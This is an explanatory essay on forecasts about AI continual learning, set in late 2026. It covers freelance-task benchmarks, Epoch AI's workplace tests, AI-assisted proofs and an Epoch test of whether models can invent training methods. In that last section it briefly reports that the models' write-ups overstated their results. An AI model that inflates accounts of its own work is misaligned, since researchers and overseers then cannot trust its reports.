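Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", according to Transformer. In August 2025, Amodei had said that Anthropic had some evidence the problem was easier than it looked. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction seems to have been wrong, at least for systems the public knows about.

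Several partial solutions did appear during the year. OpenAI's June memory update for ChatGPT, called Dreaming, works through a user's past conversations in the background to keep its memories current. Turing Post notes that this memory is part of the system around the model and is not evidence that the weights learn. Cursor does update its model's weights every few hours, but every user gets the same model. The start-up Engram comes closer to what Patel wants. Its founders say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train a separate add-on to the weights for each team they work with. They are describing their own product, so this is evidence that someone is trying the approach, but not that it works.

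Research in 2026 also found problems. *Denser ≠ Better* found that one form of self-distillation made a model forget much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did when researchers trained it on one thing after another. Turing Post describes another paper in which repeated rounds of learning made agents worse instead of building on each other.

Douglas could disagree, because "satisfying" is vague, but a manager still can't buy an assistant that reliably gets better at her particular job over six months while keeping its other abilities. Patel came closer with his prediction that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress but far from the human level. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was facing,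 which nobody had demonstrated.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The work AI can do without learning on the job would be better evidence of whether it needs that ability. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designs, animations and data analyses. An agent gets the original brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In the paper, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

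The index tests released models, whose weights normally stay fixed while they work, so this sixteen-fold rise almost certainly came from better models and harnesses, not from learning on the job. The rise is also harder to reconcile with Patel's views than progress in mathematics, because no computer program can check whether an animation is good. At 41.3%, the agent's work fell short on most projects, but other freelancers would not score 100% either, because some would do worse work than the original freelancer.

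Freelance projects are a favourable case for AI agents, though. A client who hires a stranger has to put everything important in the brief, and the job ends on delivery. Employers keep people on for years partly because much of their work can't be handed over in a brief. An agent that scored 100% could replace many freelancers and still be a poor replacement for Patel's editors.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to regular employment, giving six models tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on its general index of AI capabilities. This fits Patel's account, because Epoch's staff know things about the organisation that are hard to put in a prompt. But a model can fail such tasks for other reasons, such as careless research,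 so the result doesn't establish that the models failed because they couldn't learn on the job.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics shows how far AI can get on problems that people already know how to state. *VP ≠ VNP*, a conjecture from 1979, concerns two similar calculations on a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but the conjecture implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the table. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal research version of Claude proved the conjecture in November 2026.

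International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge chose a promising approach to the proof, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. The resulting proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The published accounts of these two proofs do not state whether the models' weights changed during the work. Anthropic used internal models and may have trained them further on related problems. Google DeepMind did this in 2024, when AlphaProof kept training on variations of mathematical olympiad problems while trying to solve the originals.

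More is known about a third project, in which 1,000 agents running on an early version of Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes how they shared what they learned:

1. Within ten minutes, the lead agent created five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work.
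2. The other 999 agents worked in groups on the statements they had to prove. When they judged 47 of these too hard for the time available, the lead agent postponed them and moved nearly everyone to the other ten.
3. One agent had put the chance of finishing the hardest part at less than 1%. About 750 agents later divided it into 2,418 subtasks, some of them ten levels deep, and proved it.

The article mentions no change to the weights. The agents' discoveries went into the database and the shared code, where others could use them. This written memory was much better than what most offices have, and it was enough for a project that took about a day and had every step checked.

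These results are strong evidence that a system can produce important new knowledge without learning as people do, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's doubt about deep new understanding. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that an earlier AI proof of a related problem combined many familiar ideas, but the Riemann proof looked very different at first glance. Mathematicians are still working out how much of it is new.

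The proofs don't favour either side in the debate about replacing workers. Patel's theory predicts that mathematics would be among the first fields where AI succeeds, because Lean accepts or rejects a step immediately and a model can try any number of times. Amodei's theory predicts the same. The proofs also didn't require learning a client's taste or remembering anything for six months.

### AI that works on its own missing abilities

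AI that lacks continual learning might still help to invent it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel in June 2025 that this was their only serious disagreement about dates. He expects that once AI is better at programming than the best engineers, research will speed up enough to produce flexible learning on the job within the same year. Without that speedup, he thinks it might arrive in 2032. He put the chance of having it by the end of 2028 at 50%. Greenblatt also thinks that AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people.

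In December 2025, Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would find the secret of general intelligence, which people have been seeking for most of a century. The mathematical results have weakened this argument, since such systems have now solved problems that people had failed to solve for even longer.

However, no proof checker can confirm that a learning method works. Someone has to run expensive experiments and judge the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, so the task was close to inventing a piece of continual learning. The experiments used thousands of dollars'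 worth of computing time, but the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

This is evidence that AI could not yet replace the researchers who invent such methods, even though it could already do much of the programming for their experiments. But the test compared models with a single successful human invention, which is a high standard because most human ideas for training methods also fail. Two newer models did better but still fell short. They already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

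### How far apart the dates are

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns any office job as well and as quickly as a person | 50% chance by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Much the same | 50% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 years after the first versions |
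| Douglas, by January 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI as good as a video editor with six months' experience | About a 50% chance within one to three years |

The people who have done most to publicise this obstacle don't expect it to last for many decades. Patel has given dates for continual learning from 2032 to the mid-2030s, which don't support the view that human-level AI is generations away. Sutskever's range ends in 2045, five years before the expert panel's median for AI that outperforms top professionals in every desk job. This is a small group, though, and people who debate AI forecasts on podcasts probably expect faster progress than most researchers do.

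Past breakthroughs are an unreliable guide to how long the next will take. Patel notes that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea behind o1 looks simple in retrospect. Mowshowitz replies that o1 took only about four months to build once OpenAI knew the idea worked. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, expects human-level AI later than many do, but thinks AI's lack of continual learning could disappear as suddenly as its weakness in reasoning did. Understanding AI reported that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

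Patel has become more optimistic about methods for continual learning. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to add it to language models. A year later he thought many existing ideas ought to work, including self-distillation and a more speculative one in which a model builds simulations of its user's work and practises in them. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or down. If it got a thumbs up, what it learned that week would go into the model weights that all users share.

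He thinks AGI could still take much longer because growth in computing power may slow. Developers have increased the computing power used to train leading models more than fourfold each year, but he doubts there will be enough chips, electricity and money to continue this after about 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on new ideas, and the chance of reaching AGI in any given year would fall sharply.
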